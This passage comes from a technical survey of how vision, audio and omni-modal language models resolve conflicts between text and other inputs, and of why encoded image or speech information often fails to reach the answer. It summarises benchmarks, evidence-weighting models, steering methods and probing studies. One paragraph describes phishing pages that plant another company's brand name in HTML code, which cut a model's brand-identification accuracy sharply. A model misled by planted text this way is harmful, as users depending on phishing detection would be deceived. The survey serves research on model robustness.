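Deng and colleagues call this "blind faith in text" and report that open models show more of it than proprietary ones on average, but the two groups overlap. On photos, Claude Haiku followed the wrong text about as often as LLaVA-NeXT-7B, and Qwen2-VL-7B did so about as often as GPT-4o. The ratio also fell with model size, from 85.5 percent for LLaVA-NeXT with 7 billion parameters to 74.4 percent with 13 billion and 67.6 percent with 34 billion.

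This matters outside the laboratory because a phishing site might plant another company's brand name in its HTML code. When models had to name the brand behind a web page from a screenshot and the page's code, a planted name in the code cut Molmo's accuracy from 87.4 to 41.4 percent. The models weren't following just any text, since irrelevant text barely lowered accuracy. LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 79.4 percent on photos paired with a random Wikipedia passage.

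The ratio also leaves out wrong answers that match neither input. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the corrupted text on 29 percent of the photo questions, which could lower its accuracy by at most 29 points, but its accuracy fell by 35. Some of its answers must have matched neither the image nor the text.

The same model also followed corrupted text more than twice as often as matching text (29 against 13 percent). The two figures come from different sets of questions, so they don't show that the model prefers false statements. Matching text usually leads to the same answer as the image, and questions where the answers agree aren't counted. The 13 percent therefore covers only questions where the model answered wrongly from one of the two inputs or worded its two answers differently.

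### A wrong text beside a recording

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *When Audio and Text Disagree*, ran the same kind of test on seven audio-language models. Their benchmark, MCR-Bench, has 3,000 samples from three tasks: answering questions about everyday sounds, naming the emotion in a voice and recognising sounds such as coughs. Each recording comes with a faithful, adversarial or irrelevant description, and the prompt again warns that the description may be inaccurate.

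Qwen2-Audio answered 87.5 percent of the questions about everyday sounds correctly from the recording alone, all of them when given a faithful description, and 1.5 percent when given an adversarial one. With adversarial descriptions, Qwen-Audio-Chat fell from 87.8 to 1.7 percent, and Audio Flamingo 2, the most resistant model, fell from 68.0 to 35.3 percent. On questions about emotion, three of the seven models scored zero with the adversarial text and three others scored 0.1 percent.

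These drops are larger than any Deng and colleagues found with images, but the test design explains part of them. GPT-4o wrote each adversarial text by reversing the correct answer, so the text answered the question directly but wrongly. For the question "Are people speaking?", the model might receive a recording of people talking with the text "There are no people speaking". The emotion task is also hard for these models, which scored between 24.5 and 49.9 percent from the recording alone. It is reasonable for a model that can barely identify the emotion in a voice to rely on a written label, even though the label is wrong in this test.

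MCR-Bench's main measure, the text influence rate, is the share of initially correct answers that adversarial text turns into wrong ones. It is above 95 percent for most models on everyday sounds. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) points out that a changed answer doesn't show that the model followed the text, since a confused model could switch to some third answer. That study instead counts how often a model follows text that conflicts with the audio, despite explicit instructions to follow the audio.

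The preference for text also persists when both inputs contain words. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) paired written passages with generated speech that contradicted them, so the models only had to understand two statements. It tested audio-language models with both orders of presentation, and the models consistently favoured the text.

### Text, picture and sound together

Tests of omni-modal models gave a different result. Yan and colleagues built 1,000 conflicts from the recognition questions in XModBench. They sorted the material into six categories, such as animals, vehicles and musical instruments, and took the text, picture and sound for each conflict from three different categories. A conflict might combine a picture of a car, the sound of a piano and the text "the bird is squawking". The model then had to choose one of three labels to answer the question "Which option best describes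 what this example is mainly about?"

The modality selection rate is the share of conflicts in which a model picks the option supported by a given input, so a rate of one third for each input would mean no preference. Eight of the ten models picked the image more than half the time. Gemini 3 Flash picked it in 82 percent of conflicts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the image in 72 percent and the text in 7 percent. The other two models, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, each picked the text in 52 percent.

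All ten models chose the sound less than 21 percent of the time, and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 chose it just 1 percent of the time. When given only two inputs, every model favoured the image over the text, the image over the sound and the text over the sound. Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 switched from the image to the text when a sound was added, and nobody has explained why a sound they mostly ignored had this effect.

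### New models or a new kind of test

The reversal could come from the newer models or from the design, which favours the picture in several ways. The text is a single line, whereas the corrupted texts in *Words or Vision* answer the question directly. The model is asked what the example is "mainly about", and a photo conveys more of the scene than a one-line remark does. The model also has to choose a label and can't report that its inputs disagree.

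Giving newer models the older texts is one way to isolate the effect of the models. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) did this in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, using the photo and document questions from *Words or Vision* and adding questions about real-world scenes from RealworldQA. They tested four small open models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Gemma 3 4B leaned towards the text more than Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash did. Qwen3.5-4B followed the image on documents but the text on real-world scenes. Some newer models therefore give images more influence, but even they don't favour the image on every kind of question.

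In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) suspected that models might favour the picture because it shows a thing directly, while the text only makes a statement about it. In half of their 8,000 samples, the picture is itself a statement, such as "A cat is involved here" in plain type on a white background. In half, the sound is a synthetic voice reading such a statement. The questions are open-ended and never mention seeing or hearing, and a language model sorts the answers by which inputs they match.

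The five omni-modal models in the test followed the image more than anything else in 18 of 20 combinations of model and condition. Both exceptions were Qwen2.5-Omni when the image was a picture of a sentence, so its preference for images was evidently a preference for photos. When the sound was a spoken statement, it followed photos 49.7 percent of the time and pictures of a sentence 12.7 percent. When a picture of a sentence was paired with a spoken statement, it pointed out the contradiction or listed all three claims without choosing in 60.1 percent of its answers.

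How often Gemma 4 E4B follows a picture of a sentence depends heavily on where the picture comes in the input. Piao and colleagues normally put the image first, then the sound, then the text. When they varied the order, using spoken statements as the sound, Gemma followed the picture 75.9 percent of the time if it came first, 46.1 percent if it came last and 17.4 percent if it came in the middle. Order mattered much less with photos. Averaged over all orders, Gemma still followed the picture of a sentence more often than the text (46.5 against 24.7 percent), but the gap was much smaller than in the standard order.

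Models follow audio more often when it consists of spoken words. When the image was a photo, Gemma followed real recordings 0.9 percent of the time and spoken statements 25.4 percent of the time. Piao and colleagues suggest that this happens because audio encoders often start out in speech recognition, which trains them to extract words, while vision encoders learn from photos. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it.

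The strongest evidence that design matters comes from two teams that used the same benchmark, MC², differently. Zhang, Ma and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the benchmark's conflicts as questions with two options. In a sample of 100, the model followed the image in 56 percent of the cases in which it followed either input. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, tested the same model on MC² and got 37 percent. They apparently didn't limit it to two options, since 12 percent of its answers matched neither input.

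Results vary even more between benchmarks. In Pan and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-OneVision-7B gave the image's answer to 97.6 percent of the questions in a conflict benchmark called MMCD, but to only 33.5 percent in MC² and 17.8 percent in CorrelationQA.

*C³PO* (2026), a benchmark that combines text, images, audio and video, describes a failure in which text or sound overrides what the picture shows. It found a wide gap between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the performance of smaller open models often collapsed when their inputs openly contradicted each other. Gemini generated the samples, which may have biased the results in its favour.

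### Preference follows reliability

Which input a model prefers may depend partly on how well it understands images. For ten of the models tested on MC², Zhang, Ma and colleagues compared how often each followed the image with its average accuracy on seven ordinary tests of visual understanding. Models with higher accuracy followed the image more often, with a rank correlation of 0.964. Every model can read both inputs in MC², but two models can both be right about a photo while one is far more certain, which may explain why they differ in how often they follow the image.

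Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, measured that certainty. They drew coloured shapes and made them harder to see by shrinking or covering the target and adding other shapes around it. They also wrote contradicting sentences of increasing difficulty. An easy one reads "The square is blue", while a harder one gives the square the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings. For each image and each sentence alone, they computed the entropy of the model's answer,

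$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer token $y$. Entropy is near zero when one answer takes almost all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. The relative uncertainty of the text is

$$\Delta H_{\text{rel}} = \frac{2\,(H^{(t)} - H^{(v)})}{H^{(t)} + H^{(v)}},$$

which runs from −2, when the model is uncertain only about the image, to 2, when it is uncertain only about the text. With a text entropy of 0.2 and an image entropy of 0.6, it is −1.

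All six models, from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families, became steadily less likely to follow the text as its uncertainty rose relative to the image's. A model's balance point is the relative uncertainty at which it follows each input half the time. For the Qwen models it was below zero, so they usually followed the text only when it was clearly less uncertain than the image. For the LLaVA models it was close to zero or above it.

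This explains why some averages are misleading. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but only because it recognized the shapes better and so was more certain of the image on more of the questions. Qwen2.5-VL favored the image more at equal uncertainty.

Barua and colleagues went further and asked how the two inputs combine. A model could simply follow whichever input it is more certain of, or it could add up the evidence from both. They borrowed a formula from research on human perception, in which people often weigh sight and touch by how reliable each one is. Let $a_T$ be the answer that the text supports and $a_V$ the one that the image supports. The log-odds of the text's answer when the model has both inputs are

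$$s_J = \log\frac{P(a_T \mid \text{text, image})}{P(a_V \mid \text{text, image})} \approx \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the log-odds when the model has only the question, $e_T$ is the change in log-odds from adding only the text, and $e_V$ is the change from adding only the image. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the same for every example in a dataset. If both are 1, each input has the same effect in combination as alone. The probability of the text's answer is $1/(1+e^{-s_J})$, so the model favours that answer when $s_J$ is positive.

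The painted banana from the first section gives an invented example. The photo shows a blue banana, the caption reads "a green banana", and the model has to choose between green and blue. Bananas are more often green than blue, so let $\pi_0 = 1$. The caption is plain, so let $e_T = 4.5$. The weights, $\beta_T = 0.6$ and $\beta_V = 1$, favour the image. The table shows the results for three versions of the photo.

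| Photo | $e_V$ | "Blue" from the photo alone | $s_J$ with the caption | "Blue" with the caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp close-up | −6 | 99% | 2.7 − 6 + 1 = −2.3 | 91% |
| Ordinary | −3 | 88% | 2.7 − 3 + 1 = 0.7 | 33% |
| Blurred | −1.5 | 62% | 2.7 − 1.5 + 1 = 2.2 | 10% |

With the ordinary photo, the model follows the caption even though it gives more weight to images, because the caption is stronger evidence and the prior favors the same answer. Blurring the photo has a much larger effect in the conflict than when the photo is the only input. Without a caption, the photo only has to outweigh the prior, which it does even when blurred, whereas in the conflict it has to outweigh the prior and the caption together.

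Pan and colleagues saw this pattern when they blurred the images in a conflict test of Qwen3-VL-8B. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model gave each answer.

| | Original | Slight blur | More blur | Most blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image's answer, from the image alone | 85.4 | 84.1 | 77.4 | 65.1 |
| Image's answer, with conflicting text | 47.3 | 40.0 | 14.1 | 3.2 |
| Text's answer, with conflicting text | 42.2 | 49.3 | 74.0 | 84.7 |

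At the strongest blur, the model could still answer about two thirds of the questions from the image, but it almost never gave the image's answer when text contradicted it. The sharpness of this drop doesn't by itself show that the model contains a switch from one input to the other, because a formula that only adds up evidence predicts the same drop.

Barua and colleagues tested the formula on 2,765 conflicts. They blurred the images at six levels and replaced some or all of the words in the passages with random ones. They fitted the weights on examples with only one input damaged, then predicted the models' choices on new examples with both damaged. The formula accounted for 80 to 86 percent of the variance in $s_J$ for three of the models and 69 percent for Gemma 3. The rule of following the more certain input accounted for only 45 to 61 percent. The same weights worked almost as well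 on images with blacked-out areas and on fluent passages that gave weaker support to their answer.

The four models are small, although a similar fit held for larger ones from the same families. The measure compares the probabilities of two given answers, not what a model writes freely, though the two largely agreed when the team checked. "Evidence" here means whatever moves the model's own probabilities, so a model that confidently misreads a photo gets a large $e_V$ from it. The formula therefore describes how a model weighs its inputs, not how it should weigh them. Wang and colleagues found on MCR-Bench that two audio models were about as confident when a false description misled them as when a true one helped them.

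The formula may also explain the result from Yan and colleagues. "The bird is squawking" is strong evidence about the bird but weak evidence about what a whole example is mainly about, so asking about the whole example makes $e_T$ small. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by measuring the evidence in three-way conflicts.

### The bias that remains

The weights measure how much preference remains after accounting for the strength of the evidence. For Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, the weight on text was 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight on images in all three datasets. Gemma 3 4B weighted the two about equally or slightly favoured text (0.96 to 1.27), and Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured text a little more (1.06 to 1.45). When Barua and colleagues fitted the weights to averages instead of single examples, the preference for text in those two models mostly shrank, while the preference for images in the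 other two remained.

Text provided stronger evidence than images in every case. With undamaged inputs, the average text moved the models 1.4 to 3.8 times as far as the average image. Part of this gap comes from how people build conflict tests, because the passages state the answer outright while an image needs interpreting. Much of the "blind faith in text" may therefore be a response to strong evidence, with a modest bias towards text adding to it in some models and a bias towards images working against it in others. In Qwen3.5-4B, text's advantage grew from 1.4 times on documents to 2.9 times on real-world scenes. This outweighed the model's bias towards images and matches its shift from following the image to following the text.

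The remaining bias is not quite fixed for a given model either. Qwen2.5-VL leaned towards images on the coloured shapes that Zhang, Wang and colleagues used, but its 3-billion-parameter version leaned slightly towards text in the Bayesian fit. Differences in model size or test materials could explain this, since larger models in a family tend to follow images more.

### Steering the choice

In many uses, the right source is known in advance. For example, a radiologist's software should follow the scan over a mistaken note. The simplest approach is to tell the model which source to favor, but the effect varies a great deal. In *Words or Vision*, telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average text preference ratio only from 16.8 to 14.2 percent. On MCR-Bench, warning Qwen2-Audio about its tendency to trust text raised its accuracy with adversarial descriptions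 of everyday sounds from 1.5 to 6.9 percent according to the paper's main table, or to 17.4 percent according to its prose.

Training on conflicts works better but can teach a model to distrust text in general. Deng and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples, some of them text-only. Its accuracy on photos with corrupted text rose from 28.7 to 71.3 percent, while its accuracy with matching text fell from 92.3 to 87.6 percent. Without the text-only examples, models tended to reject all text. Qwen2-Audio lost more accuracy with matching text after training on 1,000 mismatched pairs. On emotion, its accuracy with matching text fell from 100 to 60.6 percent, while its accuracy with adversarial text rose from 0 to 43.8 percent. On the cough-like sounds, which were not in the training data, accuracy with adversarial text rose only from 11.8 to 17.7 percent.

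Other methods change the model's internal computation while it answers, which requires some idea of where in the model the choice forms. Yan and colleagues' probes could barely predict which input a model would follow from the first 30 percent of its layers, and their accuracy rose sharply between 40 and 70 percent of the way through. But Piao and colleagues' probes were already above chance within the first two layers. That early signal may reflect features of the input that make one choice more likely, such as whether the picture is a photo, rather than the choice itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a model's leading answer tends to switch between the text's and the image's from layer to layer when the model is close to the balance point between them. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the leading answer switched an average of 1.43 times in these cases and 0.71 times in clearer ones.

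Zhang, Ma and colleagues compute a steering vector by running a model on the same questions with an instruction to use the text and again with an instruction to use the image, then averaging the difference between the hidden states at the last token. Adding this vector to the hidden states at a chosen layer, mostly in the later half of the network, pushes the model towards the text, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the image. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the image in 15.3 percent of conflicts by default, 32.3 percent with an instruction and 48.1 percent with the vector.

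Pan and colleagues adjust attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that each compute their own attention weights. They run a model on an image and text that conflict, replace one head's output with its output from a run with only the image or only the text, and measure how far the answer moves. Using ten examples, they pick the 30 heads, out of more than 1,000, that move the answer most in both directions. They raise these heads' attention scores for the trusted input and lower them for the other. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers in MC² that match the trusted input.

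| Method | Image trusted | Text trusted |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 47.3 | 42.2 |
| Instruction | 61.1 | 64.6 |
| Vector | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| 30 random heads | 47.5 | 44.6 |
| 30 chosen heads | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| All heads | 77.1 | 86.7 |
| Other input removed | 85.4 | 87.9 |

Changing the 30 chosen heads clearly works better than changing random ones, but changing all the heads works almost as well, so the gain doesn't depend on finding those particular heads. Before the softmax, the change adds up to 30 to one set of scores and subtracts the same amount from the other, which almost completely cuts off the untrusted input in the strongest heads. Deleting that input gives slightly better results in both directions, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong alternative when every question contains a conflict.

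When most inputs agree, steering is more useful than always deleting the text, because matching text improves accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 94.5 percent of the questions correctly with the image and a matching text, compared with 85.4 percent with the image alone. Pan and colleagues therefore compare the model's predictions from each input alone and steer strongly only when they differ. This keeps most of the benefit but takes extra runs of the model.

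When nothing indicates which source is right, the most helpful answer may be one that reports the disagreement. Piao and colleagues pushed Gemma 4 E4B in this direction with contrastive decoding, which computes the scores for the next word twice, once from all the inputs and once from the sound and the question only, and combines them as

$$z = 1.5\,z_{\text{audio}} - 0.5\,z_{\text{full}}.$$

When the picture and the sound were both given as statements, the share of answers that followed the image fell from 74.9 to 38.8 percent, and the share that reported the conflict or took no side rose from 7.2 to 38.6 percent. Answers still followed the sound least often, even though the method amplifies it, and some answers switched from following the image to following the text. On OmniBench, where the inputs don't conflict, accuracy went from 38.4 to 37.4 percent.

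## Information that is encoded but does not reach the answer

One explanation of the accuracy gap is that the backbone often has the information from an image or recording, but in a form or at a depth in the network that prevents the backbone from using it the way it uses words. Failing to pick up the information at all is a separate problem.

### Telling the two failures apart

Suppose a model is given a photo of a banana painted blue and answers "yellow" when asked its colour. If a linear probe can't recover "blue" from any layer, the model probably failed to encode the colour. If a probe does recover it, the error arose after the colour was encoded, although the probe can't show whether the model used the colour.

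Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. Researchers run the model on a photo of a blue banana and a photo of a yellow one, copy hidden states from the blue run into the same place in the yellow run, and let the model finish. If the answer changes to "blue", the copied states affect the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model doesn't use the color information at that point, even if a probe can read it there.

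One reason a model might not use information is the representation gap, the distance inside the model between the vectors for text and those for an image or sound of the same thing. A common measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The idea that closeness to text matters owes a lot to *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024). It proposes that a language model converts every kind of input into one shared space in its middle layers, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together, and that the language dominating its training data anchors this space. When Llama 3 read Chinese text, its hidden states from about layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English word for what came next than to the Chinese one. The paper reports the same tendency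 for images and audio. If the hypothesis is right, a model may process an image poorly because the image's vectors reach the shared space late or not at all.

### Separate parts for images and text

The most detailed evidence for late arrival comes from *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), which tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B on five tasks, each with an image version and a text version. The models had to count objects, do arithmetic, name the colour of an object from its position, recall a fact about a person or landmark, and judge the mood of a scene.

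For each version, the researchers looked for the circuit, the smallest set of components that is enough to do the task. A component is an attention head or a single neuron at one position in the input. They scored each component by estimating how much the model's preference for the right answer to one question would shift if the component took the value it has on a second question with a different answer. Millions of separate tests would take too long, so they approximated the shift from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each component.

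They then kept just enough of the highest-scoring components for the circuit to reproduce more than 80 percent of the full model's preference for the right answer, with every other component set to its value from the second question. On average, the text circuits contained 7 percent of all components and the image circuits 15 percent.

Each prompt has a data part (the image, or the text that replaces it), a question and a final token from which the model starts its answer. The table compares the two circuits at each part. Random circuits would have an overlap of zero. The swap replaces the components of one circuit with those of the other.

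| Part of the prompt | Overlap between image and text circuits | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Data | almost none | no better than random components |
| Question | 12% | little change |
| Final token | 38% | little change |

The two versions use mostly different components to process the question and produce the answer, but these components do the same job. Only the components that process the data are not interchangeable. The data swap is cruder than the others because no single word corresponds to a given image patch, so the researchers had to ignore position. This could explain some of the drop in performance.

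They also measured how similar each image token was to its best match among the tokens of the equivalent text. The similarity rose slowly and became high only in later layers. By then, the model had already moved information from the image tokens to the question and the final token, so the image tokens became more like text too late to have much effect on the answer.

### Back-patching

If the vectors become usable too late, moving them earlier should help. Back-patching does this in two runs. In the first run, the researchers record the hidden states of all image tokens at a late layer $l_{\text{src}}$. In the second, they write these into an earlier layer $l_{\text{dst}}$,

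$$h^{(l_{\text{dst}})}_{\text{image}} \leftarrow h^{(l_{\text{src}})}_{\text{image}}, \qquad l_{\text{dst}} < l_{\text{src}},$$

and let the model continue from there. For counting in Gemma 3, the best setting moved vectors from around layer 36 to around layer 5. The rest of the network could then work with text-like image vectors from near the start, without any training.

Back-patching raised accuracy on the image versions by 4.6 points on average, which closed about 32 percent of the gap. Pixtral gained 17.8 points on the task about the mood of a scene, while the other 14 combinations of model and task gained about 3.7 on average. Nikankin and colleagues tried many pairs of layers for each model and task and reported the best, so the gains are somewhat larger than a pair fixed in advance would give. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photos, the three models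 gained between 3.2 and 4.6 points.

Back-patching also runs the image tokens through some layers again, and the extra computation alone might help. To check, the team back-patched the text versions, whose vectors are text-like from the start. The text versions gained less than the image versions in about 79 percent of cases. This control is weak for arithmetic because Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3 already answered 99 percent of typed questions correctly, which left almost no room to improve. On factual recall, where typed accuracy was between 73 and 84 percent, the text versions gained more than the image versions in more than half the settings for those two models.

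Moving image vectors to earlier layers, known as back-patching, raised factual recall by only 0.3 to 2.4 points, which doesn't fit the timing explanation well. Two 2025 studies, summarised in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026), concluded that models recognise a person or place in an image too deep in the network, after the layers that would recall facts about them. If so, back-patching should help a great deal. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that identifying someone may also require better processing at the question's tokens, which back-patching doesn't directly change.

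Repeating the procedure beyond the first round reduced accuracy in all but one combination of model and task, probably because the vectors drifted further from anything the layers had processed in training.

### Speech that comes close to its transcript

Speech is easier to compare with text than images are, because each stretch of a recording corresponds to particular words. In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this correspondence to measure the representation gap word by word. They built eight speech models by attaching the Whisper encoder to four text models and training each in two ways. One method updated all the text model's weights, and the other, LoRA, froze them and trained a small set of added weights.

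The speech models scored about 25 points lower on spoken questions than the original text models did on typed ones. About 9 of those points were lost because training weakened the backbone's performance on text. The remaining 16 were the difference between the same model's scores on typed and spoken questions.

The team's measure of closeness, the alignment path score, finds the most similar speech vector for each word or piece of a word in the question. It then averages these best similarities over all $T$ text tokens and all $L$ layers:

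$$\mathrm{APS} = \frac{1}{L\,T}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\max_i\, \cos\!\left(h^{\text{speech}}_{l,i},\, h^{\text{text}}_{l,j}\right).$$

The best-matching speech vectors came in almost the same order as the words, with a rank correlation of 0.85, although the training did not require this.

Among the LoRA models, the score accounted for 81 percent of the variation in the accuracy gap, and a simpler measure, the similarity between the average speech vector and the average text vector, accounted for 75 percent. Both accounted for much less in the fully retrained models. Each data point was a snapshot of one of the eight models during training, and anything that improves steadily during training would correlate with a shrinking gap. In the smallest LoRA model, for example, the gap fell from 33.5 points after 2,000 training steps to 15.6 after 10,000.

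To test for a causal effect, Xiang and colleagues turned the speech vectors to point in the same direction as their matching text vectors, either for the three worst-matched tokens or for all of them. The table shows percent accuracy on spoken general-knowledge questions.

| Model and training | Typed | Spoken | Spoken, three tokens turned | Spoken, all tokens turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 47.9 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 38.9 |
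| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 43.6 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 53.2 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 41.1 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 34.0 |

The paper reports relative gains of 7.52 and 4.19 percent for the two LoRA models, or 3.4 and 1.6 points. Turning the vectors helped three of the four models and hurt the fourth. In one corrected answer, a model had mistaken "Brittany" for "Britain". The method needs the written question, so it can test an explanation but can't fix a voice assistant.

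Closeness may still not be enough. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, asked whether speech that lies close to text in the middle of the network also leads to the same answer. They measured closeness with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of vectors by their internal patterns. Let $K$ be the table of similarities between every pair of positions in the spoken question and $L$ the same table for the typed question, both adjusted so that their rows and columns average zero. Then

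$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|L\|},$$

where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds them up. A score of 1 means that the two patterns are the same apart from overall scale.

They also followed the answer as it formed, by using the logit lens to read a probability $q_\ell$ for each candidate answer at every layer $\ell$. The margin

$$m_\ell = q_\ell(\text{correct}) - \max_{c \neq \text{correct}} q_\ell(c)$$

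is positive when the model favours the correct answer at that layer.

In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the representations of spoken and typed questions became similar across a broad band of middle layers, but their margins diverged in the last layers. Out of 1,000 reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 233 correctly only when they were typed and 107 only when they were spoken. Over the last six of its 28 layers, the typed version had the larger margin on the 233 questions, by 0.135 on average, and the spoken version had the larger margin on the 107, by 0.230.

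This difference partly follows from the method, because the last layers produce the answer and the team sorted the questions by whether the answer was right. The more useful finding is that similarity in the middle layers did not prevent the difference. One possible reason is that CKA summarises a whole question, so an error in one crucial word could change the answer while barely affecting the score. Accuracy fell most on puzzles that require following who is lying through a chain of statements, from 89.6 percent on typed questions to 52.0 percent on spoken ones. On navigation puzzles it was 58.0 percent for both.

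Qwen2-Audio had a different problem: its internal representations of spoken and typed questions never became very similar. Its accuracy gap was 43.1 points on a spoken version of MMLU but 2.2 on the reasoning questions, so weak similarity doesn't produce a large gap on every test. Hsu and colleagues suggest that models like Qwen2-Audio need better speech representations, while models like Qwen2.5-Omni need improvement in the late layers.

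Simpler ways of making speech vectors resemble text vectors can reduce accuracy. When Hsu and colleagues adjusted the mean and spread of Qwen2.5-Omni's speech vectors to match those of text, accuracy on the reasoning questions fell from 62.3 to 46.8 percent with the adjustment at the input layer, and to 61.2 percent with it at the last layer. When Xiang and colleagues matched the lengths of the vectors instead of their directions, accuracy fell in seven of eight tests. These backbones evidently rely on some of the difference between speech and text vectors to process speech.

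Hsu and colleagues also sharpened how Qwen2.5-Omni's last layers attend to the speech. The model then favoured one of two answers more strongly, but they did not test whether the favoured answer was right more often.

### Points on a chart

For images, the clearest probe results come from questions about simple charts. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 768 generated scatter plots with 1 to 16 points. The models had to count the points, give the position of one, measure the distance between two, find the highest or lowest, or compute the mean. All three models, LLaMA-3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B, always counted correctly when a plot had one point and never did when it had 16.

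The team trained probes to recover each point's coordinates and tested them on combinations of $x$ and $y$ left out of the training data, so that a probe could not succeed by memorising positions. The probes were 100 percent accurate in all three vision encoders but less accurate in the language layers. Their accuracy there dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision and never recovered, while in InternVL3 it stayed fairly high. InternVL3 was also the only model that could list the coordinates of many points nearly without error. LLaMA-3.2's accuracy at listing them fell from 91 percent on the simplest plots to 20 percent on crowded ones.

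This suggests that the models lose positions at the handoff between encoder and backbone. However, these probes can only read information that a weighted sum can extract, so when they fail in the language layers, the backbone may have lost the coordinates or may store them in a more complicated form.

Tartaglini and colleagues then bypassed the handoff by starting the model's reasoning with the true coordinates in text. LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision improved substantially on the basic questions. When the models had to start from coordinates they had listed themselves, the gains were small or negative, except in InternVL3, whose own lists were nearly perfect.

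Text did not help with every kind of chart question. On plots with 16 to 128 points, giving the models the true coordinates as text lowered accuracy on four kinds of question: how strongly two quantities correlate, which cluster a point belongs to, what kind of curve fits the data and which point is an outlier. The coordinates contain the whole pattern, but these models evidently found it more easily in the picture.

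Training on up to 100,000 chart questions raised the three models' scores on the combined tasks to between 77.7 and 85.9 percent, gains of 18.5 to 23.5 points. The failures are therefore partly due to too little training, though the team takes the remaining errors as a sign of limits in the models' design.

### Blurred photos and unchanged answers

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested whether models use what their encoders detect by damaging the part of a photo that a question is about. For a question such as "Is there a spoon in the image?", software finds the spoon and blurs it. The visual sensitivity index is the change in the model's predictions for the next token,

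$$\mathrm{VSI} = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{blur}}(y)},$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability of token $y$ with the original photo and $p_{\text{blur}}(y)$ its probability with the blurred one. The index is zero when the blur changes nothing. Depending on the model and the benchmark, between 40 and 97 percent of questions had an index below 0.05. Six vision-language models also tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40.

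Zhang then took 83 questions on which blurring the image had barely changed Qwen3-VL-8B's predictions. For each of the six models, a probe on its vision encoder told blurred photos from sharp ones with 72 to 79 percent accuracy, against 50 percent for guessing. The models' most likely next token changed on only 2 to 11 percent of the same questions. On a comparison set of questions where the blur had affected Qwen3-VL, the probes reached 86 to 91 percent and the answers changed far more often. The language models can therefore respond to visual changes, and Zhang concludes that the signal fails to reach the answer on particular questions.

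Qwen3-VL's low rate of 2 percent largely reflects how the 83 questions were chosen, so the rates for the other five models, between 6 and 11 percent, are better evidence. Zhang also subtracts the share of changed answers from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of 66 to 71 points, but the two numbers have different baselines, since a probe with no information still scores 50 percent.

A more basic problem is that the probe detects blur, which the question doesn't ask about. If a blurred dog is still recognisable as a dog, a model that answers "yes" both times has used the photo correctly. On POPE, a test that asks whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL answered 89.5 percent of the least sensitive fifth of questions correctly and all of the most sensitive fifth, so low sensitivity went with more errors. On MMVP, a test of basic visual details, the relationship reversed: it answered 85 percent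 of the least sensitive fifth correctly and 75 percent of the most sensitive. The chart probes avoid this problem because they recover the same coordinates that the questions ask for.

### Different data, different structure

If models fail because their image vectors don't match their text vectors, simply making models larger might solve the problem. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, predicts that sufficiently good image and text models will converge on the same representation. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that the models won't converge, because images and captions contain different information.

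A vision model gives two street scenes from a standard photo collection a cosine similarity of 0.96, but a text model gives their captions only 0.44, because one mentions red double-decker buses and the other a spire. Two captions about a small bird on a branch score 0.97, while the photos they describe score −0.06. Overall, similarity scores differed about three times as much between vision and text models as between two models of the same modality.

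The argument has a mathematical core. Let $v_i$ be the vision model's vector for concept $i$ and $w_i$ the text model's vector. A linear map that turns every $v_i$ into $w_i$ exists if and only if, for every choice of numbers $a_i$,

$$\sum_i a_i v_i = 0 \quad\text{implies}\quad \sum_i a_i w_i = 0.$$

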